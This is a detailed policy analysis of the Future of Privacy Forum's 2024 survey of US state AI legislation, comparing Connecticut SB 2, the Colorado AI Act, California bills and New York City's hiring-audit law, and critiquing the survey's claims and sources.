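# Jordan Francis and the Future of Privacy Forum's 2024 Survey of US State AI Regulation

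## Connecticut SB 2 and the Colorado AI Act, 2023 to July 2024

*U.S. State AI Legislation* surveys how American state legislatures were trying to regulate artificial intelligence. Tatiana Rice, Jordan Francis and Keir Lamont wrote it for the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a non-profit in Washington, DC, which published it in September 2024. Their main finding was that lawmakers were concentrating on AI that helps make important decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. Much of what they described had developed that spring in two bills: Connecticut's Senate Bill 2 (SB 2), which failed, and Colorado's SB 24-205, the Colorado AI Act, which became law.

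Francis is a lawyer on FPF's US legislation team and mainly a privacy specialist. He was Policy Counsel when the survey came out and has since become Senior Policy Counsel, the title in his staff profile, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Jordan Francis*. Before FPF, he spent a year as a research fellow at Washington University's Cordell Institute. According to the Cordell Institute's *Jordan Francis, JD*, he co-wrote a model statute there on "data loyalty," the idea that companies owe a duty to the people whose data they hold.

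Companies, academics, advocacy groups and foundations support the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF). *Trends in U.S. State AI Legislation*, an FPF slide deck that previewed the survey, reports more than 220 member companies and more than 55 academics among FPF's supporters. FPF has said that it does not usually back or oppose particular bills.

One example illustrates most of the terms in these bills. Suppose an employer buys software that reads résumés and scores applicants. The firm that built the software is the developer, and the employer is the deployer. Rejecting an applicant is a consequential decision, meaning one that has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's access to things like a job, a loan, housing or health care, or on their cost or terms. If the score counts for enough in that decision, the software is a high-risk AI system. If the software learned from the employer's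 past hiring to mark down applicants over fifty, that is algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful or unjustified differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavors people because of a protected trait such as age, race or disability.

SB 2 and the Colorado act both gave developers and deployers a duty of care to take reasonable steps against discrimination they knew about or could have foreseen. The division of responsibility between them came from privacy law, which separates the company that decides how to use personal data from the contractor that processes it. The two senators behind the bills had both sponsored their states' privacy statutes.

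### SB 2 in Connecticut

In 2023 Connecticut passed a law on state agencies' use of AI and set up a working group to study its use by private businesses. State Senator James Maroney, a Democrat from Milford, was working on the same questions with legislators from other states. Insurance Journal listed Connecticut, Colorado, Texas, Alaska, Georgia and Virginia as part of the effort. The group had about 30 members from both parties, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections*. Congress had not acted, and the legislators hoped to avoid conflicting state laws.

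Accounts differ on who started the group. FPF credited itself in *Colorado Enacts First Comprehensive U.S. Law Governing Artificial Intelligence Systems*, its notice on the Colorado signing. Rice credited Maroney in an op-ed for the CT Mirror, a Connecticut news site. The September survey says only that FPF "helped convene" the group.

Maroney released the text of SB 2 in February 2024. *Connecticut's AI Vision*, by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, describes a bill with one set of duties for high-risk AI systems and another for generative AI. It would have started to apply in July 2025. Senators then rewrote much of it. Rice's *Connecticut Senate Bill 2 Two-Pager Cheat Sheet* summarizes the version that the Senate passed, which would have taken effect in February 2026. In that version, the main requirement for developers of generative AI was to watermark synthetic content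 so that others could detect it.

SB 2 also covered subjects unrelated to hiring or lending. The Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Maroney Leads Advancement of Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2024) gave the most space to deepfakes, AI-made images or recordings of things that never happened. The bill would have made it a misdemeanor to distribute a deepfake that attributed false words or actions to a person and was likely to hurt a candidate's chances, with heavier penalties for anyone seeking an audience of 10,000 or more. It would also have extended the criminal law on intimate images to cover fakes. State agencies would have had to study how generative AI could improve their work. The state would have added AI to its workforce training, opened an online academy for residents and planned a shared computing service. A new working group would have considered what to do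 about general-purpose models.

The bill passed easily in committee. LegiScan's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records votes of 22 to 0 in the General Law Committee on March 12 and 29 to 6 in Judiciary on April 22. Two days later the Senate passed it 24 to 12, with every Republican opposed. Stephen Harding, the Republican leader, said senators were rushing the most complicated bill of the session, and he feared it was "full of unintended consequences." Some advocates thought the bill was too weak and wanted senators to restore a rule requiring companies to tell consumers more before using AI to make decisions about them.

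CBIA, the state's main business lobby, raised the most detailed objection, which concerned small employers. Its *Senate Approves Sweeping AI Legislation* (2024) used the example of a firm that buys hiring software off the shelf. The bill exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees, but only if they did not train the system on their own data, and it did not define "train." CBIA argued that hiring software presumably needs tuning to the employer that uses it, so the firm would lose the exemption. It would then have to give each rejected applicant a statement of reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal.

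CBIA also described the exemption as a release from all the notice rules and from enforcement. But according to Rice's summary, it lifted only the requirements for a risk management program and an impact assessment, a written review of the system's purpose, data, risks and safeguards. Small firms still had the duty of care and had to give notices to applicants. If Rice is right, CBIA had understated its own complaint, because even an exempt employer would have had to explain its decisions to the applicants it rejected.

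The House placed SB 2 on its calendar on April 25 but never voted on it. Plural's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists no later action. Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, had said through a spokesperson that he worried about stifling innovation in a fast-moving field, and MultiState's *The Return of Connecticut's SB 2* (2025) attributes the stall to his veto threat. The bill's deepfake provisions also failed. By MultiState's count, 21 other states had a rule on non-consensual sexual deepfakes in early 2025, and Connecticut still had none.

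### From Connecticut to Colorado

On May 8, 2024, the day Connecticut's session was due to end, Colorado's legislature gave final approval to a bill with the same framework. Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of Colorado's Senate and one of the lawmakers working with Maroney, had introduced it on April 10. The House passed it 41 to 22 and the Senate 28 to 7. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17, making Colorado the first state with a broad law on high-risk AI.

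Two months later Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024), in *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, a policy brief for FPF, identified SB 2 as the model for the act. Both texts define a high-risk AI system as one that makes a consequential decision or is a "substantial factor" in making it, the middle of three tests then in circulation for how much an AI system must contribute before the law applies. Both divide duties between developers and deployers. Under both, a firm that met the listed requirements would be presumed to have taken reasonable care unless the state proved otherwise. People harmed by a decision could ask for reasons, correct their data and appeal, and only the attorney general could bring a case under the new law.

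The table below compares SB 2, as Rice summarized it after the Senate vote, with two versions of Colorado's bill. The middle column follows the bill as introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024). The last column follows the Colorado General Assembly's amended text of the bill and its official summary of the act, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

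| | SB 2, passed by Connecticut's Senate, April 24 | Colorado bill as introduced, April 10 | Colorado AI Act as signed, May 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Substantial factor" | Assists in the decision and can alter its outcome | A "key factor" in a human's decision | Assists in the decision, can alter its outcome and comes from an AI system |
| Telling the attorney general about discrimination | Documents on request only | Developers and deployers, within 90 days | Developers and deployers, within 90 days |
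| Watermarking of synthetic content | Yes | Yes | No |
| Right to cure a violation within 60 days | Until June 30, 2026 | From July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026 | No |
| General-purpose models | A working group to make recommendations | Documentation duties for developers | No separate duties |
| Criminal justice decisions | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general and district attorneys | Attorney general |
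| Start date | February 1, 2026 | July 1, 2025 | February 1, 2026 |

The middle column suggests that Connecticut and Colorado borrowed from each other, which would be consistent with the two sponsors trading drafts. Rice and colleagues wrote in their September survey that SB 2 "debuted" the term "substantial factor" and that Colorado took it up later, but the term was already in Colorado's bill on April 10. SB 2 began with the stricter "controlling factor," and CBIA's *Senate Refers Amended AI Bill to Judiciary Committee* (2024) reports that this wording remained after an amendment of April 17. Connecticut changed it only in the version that its Senate passed a week later. The following year, MultiState still gave "controlling factor" as the 2024 bill's standard, which was true only of the early drafts. The definition seems to have moved from Connecticut to Colorado, which started with "key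 factor" and ended with something very close to Connecticut's formula.

The 90-day rule is the one place where the July brief stresses that Colorado went further than Connecticut. Under the Colorado act, a developer that learns its system has probably caused discrimination, through its own testing or from a credible report by a deployer, must tell the attorney general and every known deployer within 90 days. A deployer that discovers discrimination must also notify the attorney general. SB 2 as passed by the Senate had no such rule, so the brief is correct about the two final texts. But the February draft of SB 2 did require firms to report discrimination to the attorney general, a duty that Connecticut later dropped and Colorado kept.

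Technology companies disliked it and argued, according to the brief, that a developer is badly placed to discover discrimination by its customers. Rice, Lamont and Francis added that a firm may struggle to tell a biased result for one person from an illegal pattern against a group. In the résumé example, the vendor might hear from one employer about one older applicant and have to decide whether it must report the case.

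Colorado's legislators cut more from the bill than they added. On April 10 the bill included the watermarking rule and the duties on general-purpose models. By May 2 the definitions in the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Second Reading Amendment L 003* (2024) no longer covered developers of general-purpose models, and the official summary of the finished act lists neither provision. The only remaining requirement that applied beyond high-risk systems was to tell consumers when they are dealing with an AI system.

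The Colorado act also dropped the right to cure, an important protection for companies. As first drafted, this right required the state to give notice of a violation and, where a fix was possible, to wait 60 days before suing. The act still gave companies an affirmative defense, as SB 2 had. To use it, a company must prove that it found and fixed the problem itself and that it follows a recognized risk management framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

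Other changes favored businesses. The final text excludes many ordinary tools, such as calculators, spreadsheets and spam filters, unless they make or substantially influence a consequential decision. It also limits a developer's duty of care to risks from the "intended and contracted uses" of its product, which MultiState did not find in the 2024 Connecticut bill.

Polis still signed the bill "with reservations." Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) quotes him asking industry and others to "fine tune the provisions" before the law took effect. In his letter, he warned several times about stifling a young industry, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. He also hoped the law would advance the national conversation.

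Polis also asked legislators to reconsider the definition of algorithmic discrimination, which is central to the act, and to focus on intentional discrimination. Rice, Lamont and Francis read the definition as covering disparate impact as well as deliberate bias. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages one protected group more than another. For example, software that penalizes gaps in employment may reject more mothers than fathers. The brief also presents the opposing view of federal regulators, data scientists and civil rights advocates, that a rule that excluded disparate impact would miss much of the problem. Their view is the stronger one for software, since a scoring model has no intentions for a court to discover and its maker may not have intended to discriminate. In *A First for AI*, its summary of the brief, the Future of Privacy Forum said that the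 governor's concerns might well lead to changes in the law. Colorado replaced the act in May 2026, before it had applied to anyone.

### FPF's double position

After the Connecticut vote, FPF issued a statement, *Setting the Stage*, in which Rice called SB 2 "a groundbreaking step towards comprehensive AI regulation" and said she looked forward to more work with Maroney. In her op-ed, she wrote that Connecticut could assert its leadership "by embracing SB 2" and closed by asking whether the state would seize its opportunity. This reads as an endorsement from an organization that does not usually back bills, although the op-ed carried only Rice's name, not Francis's. Rice also cited the multistate group as evidence that lawmakers had prepared the bill carefully, but did not mention that FPF had helped to convene the group.

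That September, Rice, Francis and Lamont reported that state lawmakers had introduced the approach in SB 2 and the Colorado act more often than any other. Some of that agreement came out of the group FPF had helped to assemble, so it is weaker evidence than if the same number of states had arrived at the idea separately. The survey's sources for what lawmakers wanted from the framework have a similar tilt. It cites an April 2024 forum with six legislators, one from each of the six states that Insurance Journal had listed, and a Connecticut Senate Democrats' press release about Maroney. But the group cannot account for all the legislation. California had a separate line of bills, starting with AB 331 in 2023, that used different terms and proposed to ban discriminatory tools outright, and other states borrowed from those bills.

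FPF disclosed in the survey's introduction that it had worked directly with state policymakers on numerous proposals and helped to convene the multistate group. The acknowledgments list Maroney, the sponsor of SB 2, as a reviewer, along with staff from the software company Workday, the trade association BSA, Consumer Reports and the Center for Democracy and Technology, and add that being listed does not imply endorsement. A careful reader could therefore learn of FPF's connection to Maroney, but the survey does not mention that one of its authors had urged Connecticut to embrace the bill.

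## How the September 2024 report sorted the bills and defined their scope

Rice and colleagues drew on what they considered the key AI bills of 2023 and 2024 and on their conversations with state policymakers. Their outside reviewers included both sides of the main drafting dispute: Workday, which sells hiring software and had been promoting its own model bill, and Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who had publicly attacked a central phrase in that bill.

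The Future of Privacy Forum did not publish a full list of the bills it reviewed. Its slides previewing the survey give totals of about 112 relevant bills in about 33 states, of which 17 had become law and 11 counted as "key." Its *Report Supplement* (2024) has a table of the measures that the survey cites most, which breaks down as follows.

| Category | Entries | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential decisions in general | 6 | Colorado AI Act, Connecticut SB 2, California AB 2930, Virginia HB 747, Vermont H 710, Washington HB 1951 |
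| Employment decisions | 2 | Illinois HB 3773, New York City Local Law 144 |
| Data privacy | 2 | Minnesota's privacy act, California's draft privacy rules |
| Generative AI | 6 | Utah SB 149, New York S 9450A, four California bills |
| Frontier models | 1 | California SB 1047 |

The table marks only five of these 17 entries as enacted, and one of the five is a city law. The 17 enacted bills on the slides are therefore a different set. Seven of the table's entries come from California.

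### Was it the most prevalent approach?

Rice and colleagues called the regulation of consequential decisions the "most prevalent" approach among state legislators. Their numerical support is a footnote reporting that at least seven proposals in 2024 used the term "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and at least ten used "automated decision tool" or a similar term. If no bill used both, that is at least 17 bills, about 15 percent of the 112 on the slides. These bills could still be the largest single group, but nobody can check this without the full list, and generative AI has as many entries as this group in the supplement's table.

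By contrast, Rubenstein (2024), in *AI Policy Tracker*, a survey for Consumer Reports from the same month, found 20 bills on automated decisions in 12 states and 111 on deepfakes in 43 states. Deepfakes were the largest category by far. Governors had signed 34 of the deepfake bills but only two of those on automated decisions, the Colorado AI Act and Illinois's HB 3773. Bills to set up a task force or commission a study, at 35, also outnumbered those on automated decisions. Rubenstein left out bills that were mainly about privacy and counted identical bills in two chambers once, so the totals do not match FPF's exactly, but the gap between 20 and 111 is too large for that to matter. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports, who reviewed FPF's survey, helped supervise Rubenstein's research.

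The claim is defensible if it means that most bills setting general rules for companies that build or use AI took this approach. It is wrong for state AI legislation as a whole, the subject named in the survey's title. FPF's launch notice, *FPF Unveils Report on Emerging Trends in U.S. State AI Regulation*, went further and called the framework the one "most frequently adopted by lawmakers." Lawmakers had introduced it often, but only Colorado had enacted a broad version.

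The survey has no category for election deepfakes. It lists SB 2 under consequential decisions, although the bill would also have made some election deepfakes a crime. Rubenstein found deepfake bills in 43 states, so the slides' total of about 33 states cannot include all of them.

FPF covered the subject separately in *Synthetic Content* (Spivack, 2024), published in October 2024. The report lists 21 election measures that legislatures in 17 states passed that year. Louisiana's governor vetoed one of them, and a federal judge temporarily blocked another, from California, on free speech grounds. Jameson Spivack was the sole author and thanked Rice, among others, for contributions and feedback. Amber Ezzell had written FPF's comment to the Federal Election Commission on AI in campaign advertisements a year earlier.

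In their first finding, Rice and colleagues wrote that state lawmakers were "primarily focused" on consequential decisions, without limiting the claim to bills other than those on deepfakes. A reader who knew only the survey would not learn that legislatures had spent much of 2024 on fake videos and images. There is a reasonable case for treating the two subjects separately. As Spivack pointed out, deepfake laws prohibit certain conduct and give victims a remedy, whatever tool the offender used. A law on consequential decisions tells companies how to build and run a system.

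### The alternatives

In July 2024 the Future of Privacy Forum called its main category the "risk-based approach." The September survey renamed it "Governance of AI in Consequential Decisions." Of the other kinds of law, only those on particular technologies got their own chapter, and most of the rest were covered in boxes beside the main text.

Some bills covered a single sector. Illinois's HB 3773 deals with AI in employment, so it would give job applicants some protection that it would not give borrowers or tenants. It leaves much of the detail to the state's Department of Human Rights, which can write rules to implement and enforce it. Georgia's HB 887 covered AI in health care.

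Other laws, such as Maryland's SB 818 and Connecticut's SB 1103 of 2023, apply to the government's own use of AI. Rice and colleagues found that most states that went on to regulate business had started with such laws. Public agencies also make some of the most serious decisions about people, such as those on benefits and criminal justice.

Minnesota put similar protections into its general privacy law. Residents can "question the result" when a company uses profiling to make a significant decision about them. They can learn the reason for the decision and what they might do to get a different one. California's privacy agency was drafting rules on automated decisions under an existing privacy statute, so it did not need a new AI law.

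Legislators working on generative AI mostly wanted to require disclosure. Rice and colleagues describe Utah's SB 149 as requiring businesses and individuals to disclose clearly when a consumer is dealing with generative AI and not a person. Spivack describes a narrower duty that applies to people in state-licensed occupations. Two California bills were awaiting the governor's signature. SB 942 would require providers to offer a tool for detecting content their systems had produced, and AB 2013 would require developers to publish information about their training data.

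California's SB 1047, also awaiting signature, was aimed at frontier models, the largest general-purpose systems. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold taken from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and ten times the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. Developers would have had to certify that they had a written safety protocol and could shut a model down completely. Legislators worried about the effect on open-source software, where many people adapt a model that someone else has released. A late amendment therefore excluded models made by fine-tuning a covered model if the fine-tuning used less than $10 million of computing power.

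Supporters of such thresholds argue that very complex models may be more dangerous. Critics answer that computing power is a poor measure of risk and that these laws address speculative harms while neglecting proven ones such as biased decisions. The second criticism is weaker than the first, because a state can address both kinds of harm. California's legislature was considering AB 2930, on automated decisions, in the same session. But a threshold of 10^26 operations does miss most of the systems discussed in the rest of the survey, including résumé-scoring software, which can reject people unfairly with far less computing power.

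### What counts as high-risk AI

Rice and colleagues broke the scope of a consequential-decision bill into five parts: the definition of AI, the kind of decision, the AI's role in it, who has to comply, and what is exempt.

The report described a consensus around the definition of AI used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD defines AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. California's draft privacy rules differed, covering any technology that processes personal information and uses computation to make a decision, replace a human's decision or substantially facilitate one. A simple program that awards points for keywords in a résumé would easily fit California's description, but it is less clear whether such a program "infers" anything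 in the OECD's sense.

The bills agreed more closely on which kinds of decisions to cover. Nearly all covered education, employment, housing, lending, essential government services, health care, insurance and legal services, and nearly all applied only to decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, a phrase from European privacy law. AB 2930 had a much longer list, including utilities, adoption, voting and software that detects student cheating. Virginia's HB 747 had a shorter list and referred only to a person's "access" to things like credit. Colorado's act also covers "cost or terms," so it would more clearly protect a borrower who gets a loan but pays too much for it.

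Some lawmakers wanted their bills to cover advertising, and others wanted to limit theirs to formal decisions. If software shows a job advertisement mainly to people under forty, for example, older people may lose the chance to apply even though no one made a decision about them.

The AI's role in the decision was the hardest part to agree on. The survey distinguishes three thresholds for it. The lowest is "facilitating" a decision, as in an early draft of California's privacy rules. The middle one is "substantial factor." In Colorado, the AI's output meets this threshold if it assists in the decision and can alter its outcome, and the term includes any AI-generated content about a person that serves as a basis for the decision. As of July 2024, AB 2930 required only that the output be able to alter the outcome. The highest is "controlling factor," which HB 747 and the first version of AB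 2930 used without defining.

Suppose an employer buys software that scores every résumé out of 100. Whether the law applies depends on how the employer uses the score.

| Use of the score | "Facilitating" | "Substantial factor" | "Controlling factor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recruiter reads every résumé and uses the scores only to decide which to read first | Covered | Arguable | Not covered |
| A recruiter weighs the score along with experience and references | Covered | Covered | Probably not covered |
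| A recruiter approves whatever the score suggests without reading the résumés | Covered | Covered | Disputed |
| The software rejects everyone who scores below 60 | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Companies objected to the first column. They argued that a law on anything that "facilitates" a decision could apply to calculators, scheduling tools and Excel spreadsheets. California's privacy agency had already changed that wording before the survey came out. Its July 2024 draft said "substantially facilitate," which meant using the output as a "key factor" in a human's decision. The only example that Rice and colleagues gave for the lowest threshold was therefore out of date.

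Civil rights groups objected to the last column because of cases like the third row. An employer could have a person rubber-stamp each rejection and then claim that the person, not the software, had controlled the decision. Scherer told The Record, in *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*, that the phrase "creates a loophole that swallows the entire law." Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, added that an employer who claimed to be outside the law would not even have to tell workers that it used such a tool. Workday replied that the law should distinguish decisions that AI controls from those in which an informed person uses its output and remains accountable. The distinction is sensible in principle, but an applicant cannot tell which kind of decision she received.

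Neither side liked "substantial factor" either. Companies found it unclear, and civil rights groups thought it protected too few people.

### What happened in New York City

New York City had already adopted a narrow threshold. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit and notify applicants. The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, a phrase the city defined much more strictly than Colorado's middle test, despite the similar wording. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by a person. In the second row of the table, a recruiter who gave experience more weight than the score would usually be outside the law.

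For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for the required documents as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. Among the 267 of these employers that had vacancies in the city at the time, they found 14 audit reports and 12 notices.

Wright and colleagues did not conclude that the other employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition. It might not have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have commissioned an audit and kept it private, or published it where nobody could find it. Wright and colleagues used the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that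 comply but cannot tell how many of the rest should have. The students also did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants. The sample leaned toward companies that recruit Cornell graduates.

The researchers also emailed the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may have been right, but the law gave outsiders no good way to check. The city relied on complaints to enforce the law, and rejected applicants rarely know enough to make one. Later figures were also low. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every public audit under the law and had found 44 reports by early November 2024.

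Rice and colleagues cited the Cornell study to support the objection to "controlling factor." The citation is fair because the city's definition is closer to "controlling factor" than to Colorado's test. The study is weaker evidence about "substantial factor," which would leave employers less room to exempt themselves.

Wright and colleagues recommended that the law cover any system that turns information about job seekers into a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. Employers with the same software would then have the same duties, which they do not have now. But the law would also cover a spreadsheet that ranks applicants, which was the industry's original complaint.

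### Who has to comply, and who is exempt

New York's law also shows why most state bills regulated developers as well as deployers. It places duties only on employers, who typically rent their software. Neither they nor the auditors they hire can see how the vendor trained it. To address this, the state bills required developers to pass on information. They also allowed one firm to be both a developer and a deployer. Under the Colorado act, for example, an employer that substantially modifies a vendor's résumé software can become a developer itself. Open-source models are harder to fit into these roles because many people may have worked on one, and some may be impossible to identify.

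Exemptions took four forms. Many bills excluded common technologies, as Colorado's act did, and some excluded tools for cybersecurity or fraud detection. Colorado's list of ordinary tools may reassure businesses, but it changes little. A tool loses the exemption if it is a substantial factor in a consequential decision, and any other tool would not be high-risk anyway.

Bills also exempted companies that another regulator already oversaw. Colorado's act exempts insurers that comply with a 2021 state law on predictive models, and systems that a federal agency has approved. A third group of exemptions covered activities in the public interest, such as research, product recalls and emergency action to save someone's life.

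Exemptions for small businesses were more controversial. The usual exemption resembled SB 2's, which covered small deployers that did not train the system on their own data. Some lawmakers opposed any exemption, arguing that civil rights laws do not have one. In fact, the main federal law against job discrimination applies only to employers with at least 15 workers, though SB 2's limit was higher, at 50 employees.

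### Two model texts

The footnote's two sets of terms roughly correspond to two families of bills. SB 2, the Colorado AI Act and Virginia's HB 747 regulated "high-risk artificial intelligence systems." The other family began with California's AB 331 of 2023, which used "automated decision tool" and, according to Rice and colleagues, was the first bill in the state's legislature to use "controlling factor." LexBlog reported that AB 331 died under procedural rules and that its sponsor's office refiled it as AB 2930 on February 15, 2024. Washington's HB 1951, Oklahoma's HB 3835 and Illinois's HB 5116 used California's terms. Law360's *4 State AI Bills To Watch In 2nd Half Of 2024* (2024) describes the Illinois bill as covering tools built to be a "controlling factor" and requiring annual impact assessments.

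The families were never fully separate. Virginia's HB 747 combined Connecticut's "high-risk" with California's "controlling factor," as Connecticut's SB 2 did at first. The version of HB 747 in FPF's supplement dates from February 5, 2024, before SB 2 was filed on February 21, according to LexBlog. Virginia belonged to Maroney's group, so the two legislatures probably worked from shared drafts.

The Record obtained a confidential copy of Workday's model bill and found language closely resembling its main provisions in bills from California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington. Maroney said he had considered Workday's ideas after the company sent him the draft, and a Workday executive presented them to the multistate group on March 1, 2024. Workday also said it was "pleased to have contributed" to California's AB 2930. In *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace*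 (2026), the Communications Workers of America, a union that opposes these bills, counts at least 11 states with "Workday Bills." Its list includes Colorado, Virginia and Vermont, so it covers both families of bills.

Workday clearly helped spread the language, but similar wording does not prove that the company wrote it first. AB 331 was already public in 2023, and Workday said it had not lobbied on AI in Illinois or Rhode Island, where legislators could have copied from other states. The survey traces "controlling factor" to AB 331 and does not mention Workday's template, although two Workday employees and Scherer, its best-known critic, reviewed the text.

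By the summer of 2024 Workday's preferred threshold was losing ground. Like SB 2, AB 2930 had switched to "substantial factor" by July 3.

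## The duties, rights and enforcement rules the report found in common

AB 2930 used the same threshold as Colorado's act and Connecticut's SB 2 but dealt with discrimination differently, which Rice and colleagues saw as the main division among the leading bills. AB 2930 would have barred employers from using a hiring tool, and vendors from supplying it, if an impact assessment found a reasonable risk of algorithmic discrimination. Colorado and Connecticut chose a duty of care, with a rebuttable presumption that firms had met it if they complied with the other requirements.

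### A ban or a duty of care

Rice and colleagues called California's rule a "blanket prohibition," which describes the earlier drafts better than the later version. AB 331 and the first versions of AB 2930 barred employers from using any tool that resulted in algorithmic discrimination, even if they could not have known about it. By the summer of 2024, the ban depended on what an assessment had found.

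Suppose an employer uses résumé software for a year before anyone notices that it unlawfully marks down applicants over fifty. No court ever applied these rules, so the table is based on an interpretation of their text.

| What the employer did beforehand | Early AB 2930 | AB 2930 in mid-2024 | Colorado AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed the software, found the risk and used it anyway | Liable | Liable | Probably liable, because it knew of the risk and did nothing |
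| Assessed the software carefully and found no risk | Liable | Not liable under the ban | Probably not liable, if it met its other duties |
| Never assessed the software | Liable | Liable for skipping the assessment, but not under the ban | Liable for skipping the assessment, and loses the presumption of care |

Under the later California rule, an employer had to stop using the software if a careful assessment revealed bias, but could keep using it if a careless assessment revealed none. Under a duty of care, the attorney general could use the careless assessment as evidence against the employer.

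Rice and colleagues wrote that Colorado's limit to "intended and contracted uses" applies to both deployers and developers, but the enacted text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), applies it only to developers. If an employer broke its contract by using hiring software to choose whom to lay off, the vendor would probably not be liable for the result, but the employer still could be.

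The presumption also has a drafting flaw. A deployer gets the presumption if it has "complied with this section," but the duty of care is in the same section. Under a literal reading, the deployer would have to show that it took reasonable care before a court could presume that it had. Rice and colleagues took the sensible view that the deployer needed only to complete the required documents and notices.

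Industry representatives supported a duty of care in principle. Under such a duty, a court would weigh the circumstances and industry standards, whereas a ban is more likely to make a firm liable however careful it was. In *A Deep Dive into Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act*, an article for the National Association of Attorneys General, Alex Siegal and Ivan Garcia report a related argument from two technology trade groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association, that it was hard to pinpoint where a discriminatory result began because the cause might lie deep in the training data. That is a good reason not to punish an employer for bias it could not have found, but the groups used it to ask Governor Polis to veto the Colorado act, including its duty of care, and to strengthen existing civil rights and consumer laws instead.

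Consumer advocates worried that a duty of care departed from civil rights standards. A practice with an unjustified disparate impact can violate federal employment law even if the employer meant no harm and took care. But Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology defended Colorado's act because it covered discriminatory effects, which he called a "central tenet of our civil rights laws." Consumer Reports also wanted Governor Polis to sign it, though it asked for narrower exceptions.

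The act poses little threat to existing rights, despite fears that it would weaken them. Its presumption and affirmative defense apply only when the attorney general sues under the act. An employer facing an ordinary discrimination suit could use neither, although it might still offer its assessments as evidence of good practice. Similarly, according to Rice, SB 2's presumption would not have protected a firm from Connecticut's human rights commission.

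The treatment of disparate impact remained unsettled. Colorado's definition of algorithmic discrimination covers "unlawful differential treatment or impact." The word "unlawful" matters because a gap between groups is not illegal in itself under existing law. A court must also consider, for instance, whether the job justifies the test that caused the gap. In their July brief on Colorado, Rice and colleagues suggested that the sponsor may have chosen "unlawful" to avoid expanding civil rights law. Siegal and Garcia read the act as making it unlawful for an AI system to cause any disparate impact. The text does not support that reading, because the act requires reasonable care and does not guarantee a result. But an employer would still have had to judge whether a gap was unlawful before any court had ruled on it.

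Many bills also borrowed exceptions from a model bill by the Lawyers' Committee, a civil rights group. These allowed firms to run a system solely to test it for bias, or to use one to widen a pool of applicants and increase diversity. Without the first exception, an employer might have broken the law just by testing biased software.

### Who owes what

Each firm's duties depend on what it can see and control. A vendor knows how it built and trained its software, but contracts, privacy rules and security limits often keep it from seeing how customers use the product. An employer using the software can see whom it rejects but usually can't see the training data.

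Colorado's act required developers to give deployers a summary of the kinds of data they had trained the system on, its known limits, and the tests they had run for performance and bias. Developers also had to explain how to use and monitor the system. Deployers had to run a risk management program, notify the people the system affected, and check each year that it was not discriminating. They also had to assess its impact every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. Both developers and deployers had to publish a summary of their high-risk systems and of how they managed the risks.

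The exemption for trade secrets weakens this arrangement. A developer did not have to disclose them, and a deployer's assessment had to cover only what the deployer reasonably knew or could obtain. A vendor could therefore withhold the detail that would reveal the bias against older applicants, and the employer's assessment could still comply with the law. An employer that withheld information from an applicant had to tell her so and give a basis for it, but the vendor had no similar duty to the employer.

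Employers that rely on a vendor's assurances can also face legal action under other laws. The July brief cites a case in which the Federal Trade Commission accused the drugstore chain Rite Aid of using off-the-shelf AI without adequate testing or monitoring. Colorado's exemption for small deployers nevertheless let them rely on any impact assessment from the developer, as long as they made it available to consumers.

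The September survey lists a named person in charge of AI governance among the common requirements. The Future of Privacy Forum's supplement gives the example of AB 2930, which would have required developers and deployers to put at least one employee in charge. If that employee raised a good-faith concern about compliance, the employer would have had to look into it promptly. Colorado required only deployers to have a governance program. The program had to specify the "personnel" who managed risks, but deployers did not have to put anyone in charge of it.

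### Impact assessments and audits

An audit tests a system against particular measures, such as accuracy or the share of each group that the system selects, while an impact assessment is a written review. An audit of résumé software might show that it advances fewer women than men. An assessment should then help the employer decide whether the gap is justified and what to do about it. Rice and colleagues thought that an audit alone was usually not enough to judge a system's risk. They described both as critical tools, citing a paper by the consultancy Access Partnership and Workday, which was not a neutral source because it had its own model bill to promote.

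New York City's hiring law is the main example of a required audit. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who advance, and divides it by the highest rate of any group to get the impact ratio.

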